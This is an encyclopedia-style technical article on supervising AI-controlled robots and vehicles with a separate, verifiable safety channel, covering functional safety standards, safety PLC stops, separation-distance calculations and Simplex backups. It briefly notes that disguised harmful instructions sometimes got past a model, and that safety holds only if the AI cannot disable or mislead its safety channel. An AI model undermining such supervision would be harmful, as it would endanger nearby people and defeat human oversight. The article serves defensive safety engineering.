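# Two-channel safety architecture for physical AI: an AI controller supervised by a separate safety channel

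## Functional safety, physical AI and the two channels

A two-channel safety architecture divides control of a robot, vehicle or other machine between a primary channel, which proposes actions, and a separate, simpler safety channel, which prevents harm. In a growing number of machines, the primary channel contains a learned model. The safety channel has its own sensors, logic and access to the brakes or motors, and it can stop, limit or replace the actions the primary channel proposes. Machine builders have kept safety separate from ordinary control for decades. Physical AI, meaning AI that senses and acts on the physical world through a machine, gives them a further reason to do so, because nobody can predict everything a learned controller will do.

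### Hazards, safety functions and faults

The vocabulary comes from functional safety, an engineering discipline whose standards build on IEC 61508. That standard covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in every industry. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024), a technical report, takes its definitions from IEC 61508. Harm is injury, or damage to health, property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a robot arm that moves fast enough to break a bone. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from intolerable risk, although some risk always remains.

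Engineers reduce risk in a fixed order of preference. They first try to design the hazard out, for instance by using a weaker motor, then add guards and protective devices, and finally give the user instructions. Functional safety belongs to the second step and covers only protection that depends on something working correctly. It covers a light curtain, whose electronics have to detect an interrupted beam and cut the power, but not a welded fence, which has no parts that need to operate.

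A safety function is a defined action that brings the machine to a safe state, or keeps it there, to protect against a particular hazardous event. For example, the arm stops when the gate opens. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) gives the examples of an emergency stop, which a person triggers with a button, and a protective stop, which a sensor triggers automatically. The *IEC61508 Guide* separates two requirements for a safety function. Hazard analysis determines what the function has to do, and risk assessment determines how likely it must be to do it. A machine can meet one requirement and miss the other, for example if its stop works every time but triggers when the arm is already too close.

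A safe state is a condition of the machine in which the risk of harm is acceptable. Much industrial machinery is in a safe state when its motors have no power, so a power cut brings it there automatically. But cutting power or stopping is not always safe. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a handbook from the research institute of the German accident insurers, gives the example of vertical axes, where the load can drop when the power is cut unless the builder has fitted an additional brake. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) notes that a car that stops in the left lane of a motorway, or in a tunnel, may create a worse hazard than the one it stopped to avoid.

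"Fault", "error" and "failure" also have narrower meanings here than in everyday speech. According to Egawa and Mariani, a fault is an abnormal condition in a component, an error is a discrepancy between a measured or computed value and the true one, and a failure is the loss of the required function. For example, a cracked solder joint in a distance sensor (a fault) may make it read two metres when a person is one metre away (an error), so the arm does not stop (a failure).

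Random hardware failures come from wear and chance. Nobody can predict when a given relay will weld shut, but the failure rate across thousands of relays is steady enough to use in calculations. Systematic faults are in the specification, the design or the software. Every copy of the product has them, and they cause a failure whenever the triggering conditions arise. Only a change to the design or the procedures removes them. ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, warns in its guide *Safety of machinery* (2022) that a mistake in the specification carries through into everything that follows. Engineers worried mostly about random failures while safety functions consisted of hardware alone; ISO/IEC describe how software shifted their attention to systematic ones.

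In a two-channel design, a second copy of a component helps against random failure but may do nothing against a systematic fault. Hauke and colleagues give the example of two ordinary industrial controllers that back each other up but share a power supply, so one overvoltage can disable both. This is a common-cause failure, in which a single event or fault defeats both channels.

### Integrity levels and their failure rates

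Safety standards use grades to specify how likely a safety function must be to work. IEC 61508 and its relatives use the safety integrity level (SIL). ISO 13849, a standard for machine controls, uses the performance level (PL), which runs from a to e. Each grade corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour, given below from Hauke and colleagues and ZVEI. The figures in years are converted from these rates, assuming one machine in continuous operation.

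| PL | Corresponding SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to one dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

SIL 2 and PL d allow between one dangerous failure in ten million hours and one in a million hours. At the weaker end of that range, a fleet of a thousand machines would have one about every six weeks. A dangerous failure means that the safety function can no longer act. It leads to an accident only if someone needs the function before somebody finds the fault.

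To determine which PL a function needs, the designer asks how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. ZVEI counts exposure as high if people spend more than 5% of the operating time near the hazard or approach it more than once in 15 minutes. It considers escape impossible if a part moves faster than 1,000 millimetres per second and arrives in under a second, and possible if the part moves at 250 millimetres per second or less and takes at least three seconds to arrive.

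A control system's PL depends on more than its failure rate. Hauke and colleagues stress that the designer must also take measures to prevent systematic failures and to make the software sound, and that even the best failure figures are worth nothing if somebody uses the product in the wrong environment. An hourly failure rate cannot capture these measures, so engineers have to demonstrate them through how they specified, built, reviewed and tested the system, which is difficult with learned models.

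### What a vision-language-action model does

In the newest robots, the primary channel often contains a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs motor commands. In the formulation of *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), the model receives a state s(t) at each moment t, consisting of the instruction and the current observation, typically camera images and the robot's joint angles. It returns an action a(t), typically a small displacement of the robot's hand, which conventional control software then converts into joint movements. *VLSA* (2025) divides the model's processing into three stages. Encoding turns images and words into numbers, fusion combines them, and decoding converts the result into an action. The robot moves, the cameras record the new scene, and the cycle repeats.

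The idea that one network could do all this owes much to RT-2, a model from Google DeepMind. RT-2 represented robot actions as tokens, the units in which language models write text, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026). Its developers could therefore train it on web data and robot demonstrations together.

Most such models learn by imitation. People collect demonstrations of the task, and training adjusts the network until its choice of actions resembles theirs:

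a(t) ~ π(· | s(t)) ≈ ρ(· | s(t))

Here ρ is the distribution of actions that the demonstrators took in a given state, π is the model's approximation of it, and ~ means that the robot's action is drawn from π. Nothing in the formula refers to safety, so *Intervention-Robust VLA* concludes that even a well-trained model cannot guarantee safe execution. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) adds that a VLA does not represent the consequences of its action and has no mechanism for abstaining when the situation is unfamiliar. The paper therefore treats the model's output as a proposal for other parts of the system to evaluate.

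These robots have still become useful. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced its most capable VLA to date (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and sorted them into containers in the order the line needed, succeeding in 96% of its tasks (凤凰网科技, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026, a Chinese news report). A reasoning model kept track of the workflow, and the VLA moved the arms and hands. Google DeepMind (2026) had last updated that series of reasoning models in July. Laboratory results were more uneven. Another Chinese report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), lists rises from 0% to 93% for closing the lid of a toolbox, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

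### Why such a model has no integrity level

A SIL belongs to a safety function and to the system that performs it, so a model that only sorts brackets does not need one. A model needs one once people rely on it for protection. If nothing except the VLA keeps the arm away from a worker's head, avoiding the worker is a safety function and the VLA performs it. There is no accepted method for giving a learned controller a SIL. In January 2024 ISO/IEC reported that the mature functional safety standards did not deal with AI and that some explicitly forbade it.

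Part of the obstacle is the lack of a complete specification. Engineers verify conventional software against a document that states what it should do. A learned model gets its behaviour from data, and no document lists the right movement for every possible camera image. Reading the program does not help much either, because the behaviour lies in a very large number of learned parameters, and ISO/IEC notes that it is difficult to explain why such functions behave as they do. Törngren and colleagues conclude that there is little code to review and that the requirements needed for requirements-based testing are missing.

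The available failure counts are far from what a SIL requires, and they do not measure dangerous failures per hour. A success rate of 96% means four failed attempts in a hundred, but most of these presumably leave a bracket in the wrong place and hurt nobody. Google DeepMind has not disclosed how many trials the figure rests on or how long they took, so outsiders cannot convert it into failures per hour. In a test published with the same release, Gemini 4 Argon, a related model that does not itself move the robot, resisted 99.5% of several hundred harmful instructions disguised as ordinary requests, according to 凤凰网科技. That is a good score, but about one attack in 200 still got through. Showing by observation alone that dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours would take millions of hours without one, and the count would have to restart after every retraining that changed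 the model's behaviour.

A camera system may miss a pedestrian against low sunlight even though every component works as designed. Törngren and colleagues call this a performance limitation, as distinct from a fault, and the older standards hardly considered such problems. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, treats faults as independent of the situation on the road. Performance limitations occur in particular situations, and these are likely to be the dangerous ones, because a system can miss a pedestrian only when one is present.

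Developers can make a model safer through training. *VLSA* argues that such training usually treats safety as a penalty in the model's reward, to be weighed against success at the task, so the model's behavior near a person still depends on a probabilistic output. In a chatbot, a separate filter can catch some of the unsafe outputs that remain. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* observes that moderating content after the fact is too late when the model controls a surgical tool or a vehicle.

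### Two meanings of "two-channel"

In machine safety, "two-channel" usually refers to redundancy inside one safety function, where two circuits do the same job so that the function survives a failure in one. For example, two contacts on the same guard door feed separate circuits, and either circuit alone can cut the power. This is called one-out-of-two, or 1oo2. ISO 13849 sorts control structures into Categories by how they handle faults. Hauke and colleagues explain that in Categories 3 and 4, a single fault must not lead to the loss of the safety function. Category 4 also requires the system to detect the fault by the next time the function has to act. Where detection is impossible, the function must still work when undetected faults accumulate.

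The architecture for physical AI pairs two channels with different jobs. The primary channel performs the task, such as sorting brackets or driving a car. The safety channel cannot perform the task and only has to prevent harm. Very often the safety channel is itself redundant, with two processors that check each other, so a machine with "two channels" in the sense used from here on may contain three or more signal paths. A Category 3 certificate applies to the internal design of the safety channel and does not show whether that channel can cope with what the AI does.

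A second copy of the model would be a poor safety channel. Törngren and colleagues found that duplicating the main driving function improves availability, meaning that the vehicle keeps going when one unit breaks, but does not solve the safety problem. Neither copy is easier to verify than the original. A common cause can make both fail, and identical networks that receive the same image will tend to make the same mistake. If the developers make the two channels different to prevent this, the channels will sometimes disagree, and the system needs a way to decide which is right.

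### The argument for pairing unequal channels

The case for the architecture runs in four steps:

1. Nobody can verify the primary channel to the level that the hazard demands.
2. Engineers can verify a simpler channel to that level.
3. The simpler channel can always prevent the harm, whatever the primary channel does.
4. The safety claim for the machine can therefore rest on the simpler channel, and the primary channel needs no integrity level of its own.

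The two-channel architecture is attractive because developers can retrain the model every week, or swap it for a larger one, without reopening the safety case. The argument holds only if each of its steps is sound, and the following sections test each step.

The claim that nobody can verify the primary channel is the best supported of the four, for the reasons just given, though it describes current methods and better ones may weaken it. The claim that a simpler channel is verifiable is convincing for a function such as "stop the arm if anything breaks this light beam", which can be described on one page and has few ways to fail. It is less convincing for a car, because the backup has to find the edge of the road and steer there, which makes it simple only in comparison with the channel it supervises.

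The argument depends mostly on the claim that the safety channel can always prevent the harm. To do that, the channel must detect the danger, act in time and have a safe state to put the machine in. It is well suited to preventing collisions with people, since distance and speed are measurable. But a kitchen robot that pours cleaning fluid into a drinking glass moves slowly, touches nobody and breaks no limit that a simple channel could check. The last step of the argument, from the simpler channel to the whole machine, also assumes that the primary channel cannot disable or mislead the safety channel and that no single event defeats both.

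### The KTH supervisor of 2018

Törngren and colleagues, at the KTH technical university in Stockholm, worked out an early version of this pairing for automated vehicles. The nominal channel drives the vehicle. The safety supervisor, a simpler set of functions, takes over if the nominal channel fails and brings the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition", for example by making an emergency stop or pulling over. They describe the design as an extension of the Simplex architecture, an earlier scheme in which a monitor switches from a high-performance controller to a verified backup.

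Six principles guided the design. No single failure may cause the whole driving system to fail (P1). If the supervisor fails, the vehicle must go to a minimal risk condition (P2), since it would otherwise drive on unprotected. The design should allow different trade-offs between cost, safety and availability (P3). The supervisor should be deterministic and transparent, which favours algorithms built on explicit physical models (P4). The two channels should share no common causes of failure (P5), and their designs should fit together so that the supervisor takes over whenever necessary and only then (P6). P6 covers both errors that a safety channel can make: failing to act when it should (a missed intervention) and acting when it should not (a needless intervention).

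The supervisor runs two loops at once. One checks the nominal channel for critical errors and decides whether to switch away from it. The other continuously analyses the surroundings and plans a safe manoeuvre, so that one is ready at takeover. The supervisor has its own highly reliable sensors, but it also receives diagnostic reports, data on nearby objects and the planned path from the nominal channel. These data help it find errors, but they also mean that the two channels are not wholly separate.

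Two sets of rules govern the takeover. Internal constraints concern the health of the nominal channel. If that channel reports an error of its own, the supervisor takes control at once, and it also runs plausibility checks, such as a comparison of the path that the nominal channel planned with the path that the car is actually following. External constraints concern the traffic, and the paper expresses them as a limit on risk:

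ESC = { d : R(m, Δt) < Rmax }

A driving scenario d is acceptable if the estimated risk R over the next Δt seconds, given the observed situation m, stays below a threshold Rmax. When another driver swerves and the risk exceeds the threshold, the nominal channel should carry out a safety manoeuvre itself. The supervisor intervenes only if that manoeuvre does not happen or goes wrong.

The design assigns responsibility more clearly for the faults that functional safety already understands than for the kind of error most typical of learned perception. Both channels help detect random and systematic faults in the nominal channel. Neither channel handles common-cause faults at run time, so protection against them depends entirely on good practice during design. The authors left responsibility for the nominal channel's performance limitations, such as the overlooked pedestrian, for further investigation.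 They thought simpler and more cautious perception in the supervisor might catch some of these cases, but false alarms could create new hazards. They called their work a position paper and problem formulation, and had not yet built or tested the system. A main lesson, they wrote, was that it is difficult to write constraints that cover all relevant hazardous events.

### Three patterns in ISO/IEC TR 5469

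By the early 2020s, standards committees had begun to sort such designs into types. TR 5469 covers the use of non-AI safety functions to protect AI-controlled equipment, and it has a chapter on architecture. Egawa and Mariani, who presented the draft in November 2022, describe three patterns.

In the backup pattern, designers use conventional techniques to build a safe alternative to the learned component. A detection mechanism switches to this alternative when conditions become unsafe. The alternative may perform worse than the AI, and it may be a "null action" (doing nothing) where that is safe. The KTH supervisor follows this pattern, as does a factory robot that brakes when a scanner detects a person.

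Supervision by limits leaves the learned component in control but restricts what it can do. Designers determine a safe subset of the possible actions, either beforehand or while the machine runs, and a supervisor function applies constraints to keep the machine within it. For example, a mobile robot may choose any route but must not exceed walking pace near people. This approach interrupts the work less than a backup does, but someone must know where the limits lie and express them in quantities the supervisor can measure.

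The third pattern, redundancy with voting, is used when designers know neither a safe backup nor safe limits. Several learned components process the same task, a voter or aggregator combines their outputs, and the designers add a safety reserve. To keep the components from failing together, Egawa and Mariani recommend diversity in teams, training data, labelling rules, problem formulations, sensors and hardware. The voter may be simple enough to verify, but it can only check whether the components agree. If they all misread the scene in the same way, the voter will accept the wrong result, and there is no simpler channel behind it that can make the machine safe.

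## Safety PLCs and the protective stop

Factories commonly use a safety PLC as the safety channel. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that reads its inputs, runs a program and sets its outputs many times a second. A safety PLC adds hardware and software that detect its own faults, and an independent body has certified it for safety functions. Its program can be as short as "allow motion while the gate is closed and the scanner's field is clear". Few safety channels that could supervise a learned model have a longer track record, and the protective stop is one of the most common functions safety PLCs perform.

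### From the scanner to the motors

Suppose a VLA controls an arm that sorts brackets, and a laser scanner sits at shin height beside the arm's base. The scanner sweeps an infrared beam across the floor and times the reflections, which gives the distance to whatever stands in each direction. The engineer who sets up the cell draws a protective field on this plane. When a person steps into it, the stop proceeds as follows:

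1. The scanner switches off its two output signals. Both carry 24 volts as long as the field is clear.
2. An input module of the safety PLC reads the two signals separately and compares them. If only one has gone off, the module reports a fault, and that also leads to a stop.
3. Two processors in the PLC each run the safety program and compare results. If they disagree, the PLC stops the arm. (Some manufacturers use a single processor that computes everything twice in different encodings.)
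4. The PLC switches off two outputs that lead to the motor drives.
5. Each drive blocks the switching pulses that its power transistors need to produce torque, a function known as safe torque off. Spring-loaded brakes, which an electric current was holding open, clamp the axes.

The electronics take little of the total time. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe a cell they built at Siemens around a small humanoid. The cell's light curtain responds in 11 milliseconds, the input module takes 4 to 10, and the PLC needs 15 to 40 for a cycle, so the PLC can issue the stop 30 to 61 milliseconds after a person breaks the beam. A laser scanner is usually slower because it must detect a person in several sweeps before it sends a signal.

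Every signal in the chain must be on for the machine to move, and losing any one of them stops it. Engineers call this de-energise-to-trip. A severed cable, a dead scanner or a failed power supply therefore stops the machine just as a person in the scanner's field would. If voltage triggered the stop instead, a broken wire would disable the protection and nobody would notice until someone needed it.

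### How the chain detects its own faults

A fault can hold an output signal on even when the PLC de-energises the output, for example when an output transistor shorts or a damaged wire touches the 24-volt supply. The PLC therefore switches each output off briefly at regular intervals and reads back the voltage. The gap is too short for the drive to react. If the voltage does not drop, the output is stuck on, and the PLC stops the machine through the other output. The PLC pulses the two outputs at different times, so the test also reveals a short circuit between their wires.

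A watchdog is a timer that switches off the outputs if the program hangs and fails to reset it in time. Safety messages on a network have similar protection. In PROFIsafe, each message carries a sequence number and a checksum, and the receiver starts a stop if no valid message arrives before its watchdog runs out. Ding and colleagues used PROFIsafe over a wireless link, which they interrupted in four ways, three times each. Their robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all twelve trials. This confirms that the mechanism works, but twelve trials are far too few to estimate a failure rate.

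Diagnostic coverage (DC) expresses how good these tests are:

DC = λ(DD) / λ(D)

Here λ(D) is the rate of dangerous failures, and λ(DD) is the rate of those that the tests detect. If a channel fails dangerously once in a million hours and DC is 99%, only one dangerous failure in a hundred million hours goes undetected. How often the tests run also matters. Pulses find a stuck transistor almost at once, but a welded relay contact goes unnoticed until the relay is commanded to open.

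The chain has two complete paths from sensor to motor, with cross-checks between them, so it is a one-out-of-two arrangement with the Category 3 structure. It can survive any single hardware fault, which engineers call a hardware fault tolerance of one. Texas Instruments' *Designing functional safety architectures for industrial robots* (2022) explains that the older edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, required either PL d with Category 3 or SIL 2 with a hardware fault tolerance of one.

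Ding and colleagues cite failure rates from a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop. It ends in two contactors, heavy relays that disconnect the motors from the supply. Two standards offer methods for the calculation:

| Part of the chain | Dangerous failures per hour, ISO 13849-1 | Dangerous failures per hour, IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency-stop button | 0.91 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.12 × 10⁻⁹ |
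| Safety PLC with input and output modules | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Whole chain | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 12.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

By either method, the chain's calculated rate of dangerous failure is less than one in 9,000 years of continuous operation, much better than PL d requires. But the methods' results differ by a factor of five for the same pair of contactors and, in the other direction, by a factor of almost eight for the same button, so such figures are best read as orders of magnitude.

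The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 loosens the rule on how safety systems must be structured. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the two editions and finds that the new one still requires PL d or SIL 2 for most robots. It allows PL b or SIL 1 for a new Class I, which covers robots that have a manipulator of at most 10 kilograms, exert at most 50 newtons and move no faster than 250 millimetres per second. According to *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the robot-control maker KEBA, Category 3 is no longer mandatory if the failure rate is low enough, and single-channel safety systems may follow. A single channel can meet the same hourly failure rate, but one undetected fault is then enough to remove the protection. Losing that protection matters more on a machine whose primary channel, the AI controller,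 has no integrity level.

### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

The electrical standard EN 60204-1 defines three categories of machine stop. These stop categories are unrelated to Category 3, which describes redundancy.

A category 0 stop removes power from the motors immediately. It depends on the fewest parts of any stop category, and the five steps above end in this kind of stop. The arm then coasts until friction and the brakes have absorbed its energy, which strains the gears and may carry the arm off its planned path.

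In a category 1 stop, the drives first brake the arm under power, and the safety PLC then removes the power. This stop is gentler and often shorter than one that cuts the power immediately. Because the braking relies on ordinary drive electronics, the PLC starts a timer when it requests the stop and cuts the power when the timer runs out, whether or not the arm is still moving. With a half-second timer, an arm moving at 1 metre per second whose drives failed to brake would travel another half metre before losing power. Builders can shorten that distance by having a safety function monitor the deceleration and cut the power as soon as the arm slows too little.

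A category 2 stop brakes the arm in the same way but leaves the power on, so work can resume immediately. This suits a cell where people reach in many times an hour. Because the motors could still move the arm, the safety channel monitors position sensors on the joints and cuts the power if any joint moves beyond a small tolerance.

Restarting also needs rules. In the Siemens cell, the safety logic holds the stop until someone has cleared the area and acknowledged the stop on an operator panel. A learned model's output cannot replace that acknowledgement. A stop can also leave the task in an undefined state, for example with a part half gripped, and the model then has to continue from a scene its training may not have included.

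### Where the AI sits

The AI has no role in the protective stop. The VLA runs on its own computer and sends its proposed movements to the robot's ordinary controller, which commands the drives. The safety PLC is not on that path, and its program uses signals from the scanner, the gate and the measured joint speeds, not the model's output. A drive that has lost its enabling signal produces no torque, whatever commands it receives.

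Texas Instruments' *Dual external safety controllers* (2022) describes the traditional layout, in which control and communication run on an application processor and two separate safety controllers have their own data, clock and power connections. A learned model would run on the application processor or on a computer connected to it. To save space and money, newer designs move one or both safety controllers onto the same chips as the ordinary software, which raises the question of independence discussed later.

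The safety PLC can also enforce a speed limit while letting the arm move. It monitors the speed and triggers a stop if the arm exceeds the limit, but it normally does not slow the arm itself. The ordinary controller scales down the model's movements to keep the arm within the limit. The limit therefore holds even if the ordinary software has errors, but the robot only works productively if that software respects the limit.

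All this assumes that nothing on the AI's side can change the limits. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition requires checksums to detect changes to safety settings. They report that it also requires an assessment of cyber threats, which the 2011 edition did not mention.

### The protective separation distance

A stop that comes too late protects nobody, so the protective field has to be large enough. The method for calculating its size came from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. Hartmann and colleagues found that its formulas are now in Annex L of ISO 10218-2:2025, which is binding. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the formula and its terms:

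S(p) = S(h) + S(r) + S(s) + C + Z(d) + Z(r)

S(p) is the protective separation distance. S(h) is how far the person walks until the robot is at rest, S(r) is how far the robot moves before it begins to brake, and S(s) is its braking distance. C, the intrusion distance, allows for the part of the body that can pass the edge of the sensing field before the sensor detects it. Z(d) and Z(r) are the uncertainties in the measured positions of the person and the robot. With constant speeds, the first two terms are:

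S(h) = v(h) × (T(r) + T(s))

S(r) = v(r) × T(r)

T(r) is the reaction time, from the person's entry to the start of braking, and T(s) is the stopping time. If nobody measures the person's speed v(h), the designer uses 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walking pace.

An example robot moves at 1.0 metre per second and needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. The calculation includes 0.2 metres for intrusion and 0.1 metres for the two position uncertainties together. The table shows the result for two reaction times.

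| Term | Reaction in 0.1 s | Reaction in 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 m |
| Robot's travel during reaction | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.30 m |
| Robot's braking distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Intrusion allowance | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Position uncertainty | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| **Protective separation distance** | **1.19 m** | **1.71 m** |

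Each additional tenth of a second of delay adds 26 centimetres to the required separation distance, because the person and robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second. The person's walking accounts for more than half of the total distance in both cases, so a faster stop usually shortens it more than a more accurate sensor does.

The reaction time in this formula must be the worst case. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that it must cover the software's longest execution time, the sensor's update rate and the time needed to handle faults. For the Siemens cell, Ding and colleagues give a worst-case response of about 1.1 seconds, most of which is the humanoid's stopping time of up to one second. That total fits the wireless delay they usually saw, at most 39 milliseconds, but the watchdog tolerates delays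 of up to 192 milliseconds, which would raise the worst case to almost 1.3 seconds. Even in 1.1 seconds, a person walks 1.76 metres, which is further than the shorter side of the 3 by 1.5 metre cell.

Braking performance can also change over a machine's life. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) works through an example in which a robot's reaction slows by 60 milliseconds, its braking weakens to 1.2 metres per second squared and its position uncertainty grows by 10 centimetres. The required distance rises by almost a metre, to 2.86 metres, and the weaker brakes account for 0.70 metres of the increase. A scanner field that was correct at commissioning would then be too small. Neither the scanner nor the PLC would detect this, so someone would have to measure the stopping distance again to find it.

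The assumed walking speed matters just as much. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes, given the size of the workspace, that people approach a small, slow arm at 0.8 metres per second, which gives a distance of about 0.35 metres. At the usual 1.6 metres per second, the same arm would need about 0.53 metres.

### Limits on speed, position and force

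A fixed field treats the robot as if it always moved at full speed. The standard also permits the reverse calculation, in which the distance to the nearest person determines how fast the robot may go. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the usual formula for the highest permitted speed towards the person:

v(max) = √( v(h)² + (a·T(r))² + 2a(d − C) ) − a·T(r) − v(h)

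Here d is the current distance, a is the robot's braking deceleration, and C is the distance that must remain at the end. Their values for a UR10e, a common industrial arm, are a = 2.5 metres per second squared, T(r) = 0.15 seconds, C = 0.25 metres and v(h) = 1.6 metres per second. These give the following limits:

| Distance to the person | Highest speed towards the person |
|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.41 m/s |
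| 1.5 m | 1.02 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.56 m/s |
| 0.75 m | 0.31 m/s |
| 0.49 m or less | 0 |

Simpler schemes use zones. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors a protective field inside a larger warning field. The robot's speed falls linearly from normal at the outer edge of the warning field to zero at the edge of the protective field. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) proposes stepped speed limits for Amazon's warehouse robots, which travel at up to 2 metres per second. The limit is 1.0 metre per second within two metres of a person and 0.5 within one metre. Stepped limits are easy to check, but a robot at the inner end of a zone may still be moving too fast to stop in time, so the proposal also requires the distance to any person to exceed the braking distance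 at all times.

These limits can eliminate most of a robot's potential output. Parma and colleagues simulated 15,000 seconds of pick-and-place work beside recorded human movements. With the usual speed limit, the arm averaged 15% of its intended speed and completed 41 laps. With one of their own controllers, which predicts the person's motion and lets the arm swerve, it completed 994 laps but strayed far from its path. The gap would be smaller in a cell that people rarely enter. When a learned model controls a robot beside people all day, the speed limit may determine output more than the model's skill does.

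Position limits keep the arm within a permitted volume, for instance away from a walkway. A safety function checks the joint positions against this volume and stops the arm at the boundary. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 edition treats such software limits as full safety functions and also provides for dynamic limits, which change while the robot runs. Other functions limit stopping time and distance. A heavily loaded, fully extended arm takes longer to stop, so it has to move more slowly to stay within the same limits.

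Separation limits rule out some tasks altogether. According to the table, the arm may not approach a person at all within about half a metre, so it can never place a bracket in someone's hand. For such tasks the standard offers power and force limiting, which allows contact but keeps it below thresholds of pain. Hartmann and colleagues report limits for 29 regions of the body, with separate values for clamping, where the person cannot pull away, and for a brief impact. As *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains, the permitted force also becomes a speed limit. If the body region behaves like a spring, the limit is:

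v(max) = F(max) / √(k·μ), where μ = m(r)·m(h) / (m(r) + m(h))

F(max) is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body region, and m(r) and m(h) are the moving masses of the robot and of that region. Suppose the permitted force is 280 newtons, the stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre, and the masses are 10 kilograms for the robot and 40 kilograms for the body region. The robot may then hit the person at no more than 0.63 metres per second.

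So the model can choose freely only among movements that satisfy every active limit. Those limits depend on where people are, so the same command may go through at one moment and cause a slowdown or stop at the next.

### Listed hazards and a safe stop

For contact with a moving machine, the protective stop offers strong protection, and it does not depend on the quality of the AI. The calculation uses the robot's highest speed and its worst braking, so it covers every command that the model could issue. It also does not depend on recognising people. Himmelsbach and colleagues regard it as a drawback that ordinary sensors cannot tell a transport vehicle from a person, since the robot then slows down for both. For safety this is an advantage, because the scanner has no classification to get wrong. (AI-based detection of people is a separate matter, discussed later.)

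Negri argues that the classical standards make three assumptions that fail for AI robots at scale: behaviour is fully specified at design time, engineers can enumerate the faults, and validation happens once. The criticism applies fully to a robot whose safety depends on its AI perception. In one of his scenarios, a fleet grows from 20 robots to 50, and the delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds without any component failing. During the added delay, a robot moving at 2 metres per second and a person walking towards it get 57 centimetres closer. A separate scanner and safety PLC largely avoid this problem because their reaction time does not depend on how busy the AI is.

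The list of hazards still depends on what engineers assume at design time, because they write a safety function for each hazard they have foreseen. A VLA accepts new instructions and picks up new objects. If it picks up a knife instead of a bracket, the force limit stays the same, but the edge concentrates that force on a far smaller area of skin, and any contact measurements made with the bracket no longer apply. ISO 10218 now defines the robot "application" to include the workpieces and the task program, so this is a new application that needs a new assessment, which nobody will carry out between instructions. Restricting the robot to assessed objects would solve the problem but remove much of the model's flexibility.

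A part that leaves the gripper at speed can injure someone even after the arm has stopped. The separation distance also assumes that people walk. A person running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.2 metres before the arm in the first worked example came to rest, slightly more than the separation distance of 1.19 metres.

The protective stop also depends on the machine being safe once it has stopped. This is true of most fixed arms but not of a walking humanoid, which falls over when it loses power. Such machines need a safety channel that can keep controlling them.

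## Switching to a backup controller

The safety channel needs a second controller to keep a walking humanoid upright. This backup must be simple enough to verify and ready to take over at any moment. The Simplex architecture, a design from the 1990s, pairs an unverified controller with a verified backup and uses a monitor to select which one commands the motors. The monitor must switch to the backup before the machine reaches a state from which the backup cannot recover.

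### Origins in factory upgrades

Simplex began as a way to replace software on running machines. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) described factories that kept outdated control programs because an error in a new version could halt production. Running copies on several computers and taking a majority vote did not help. The old version outvoted the new one when engineers upgraded only a minority of the computers, and a bug in the new version brought the system down when they upgraded the majority.

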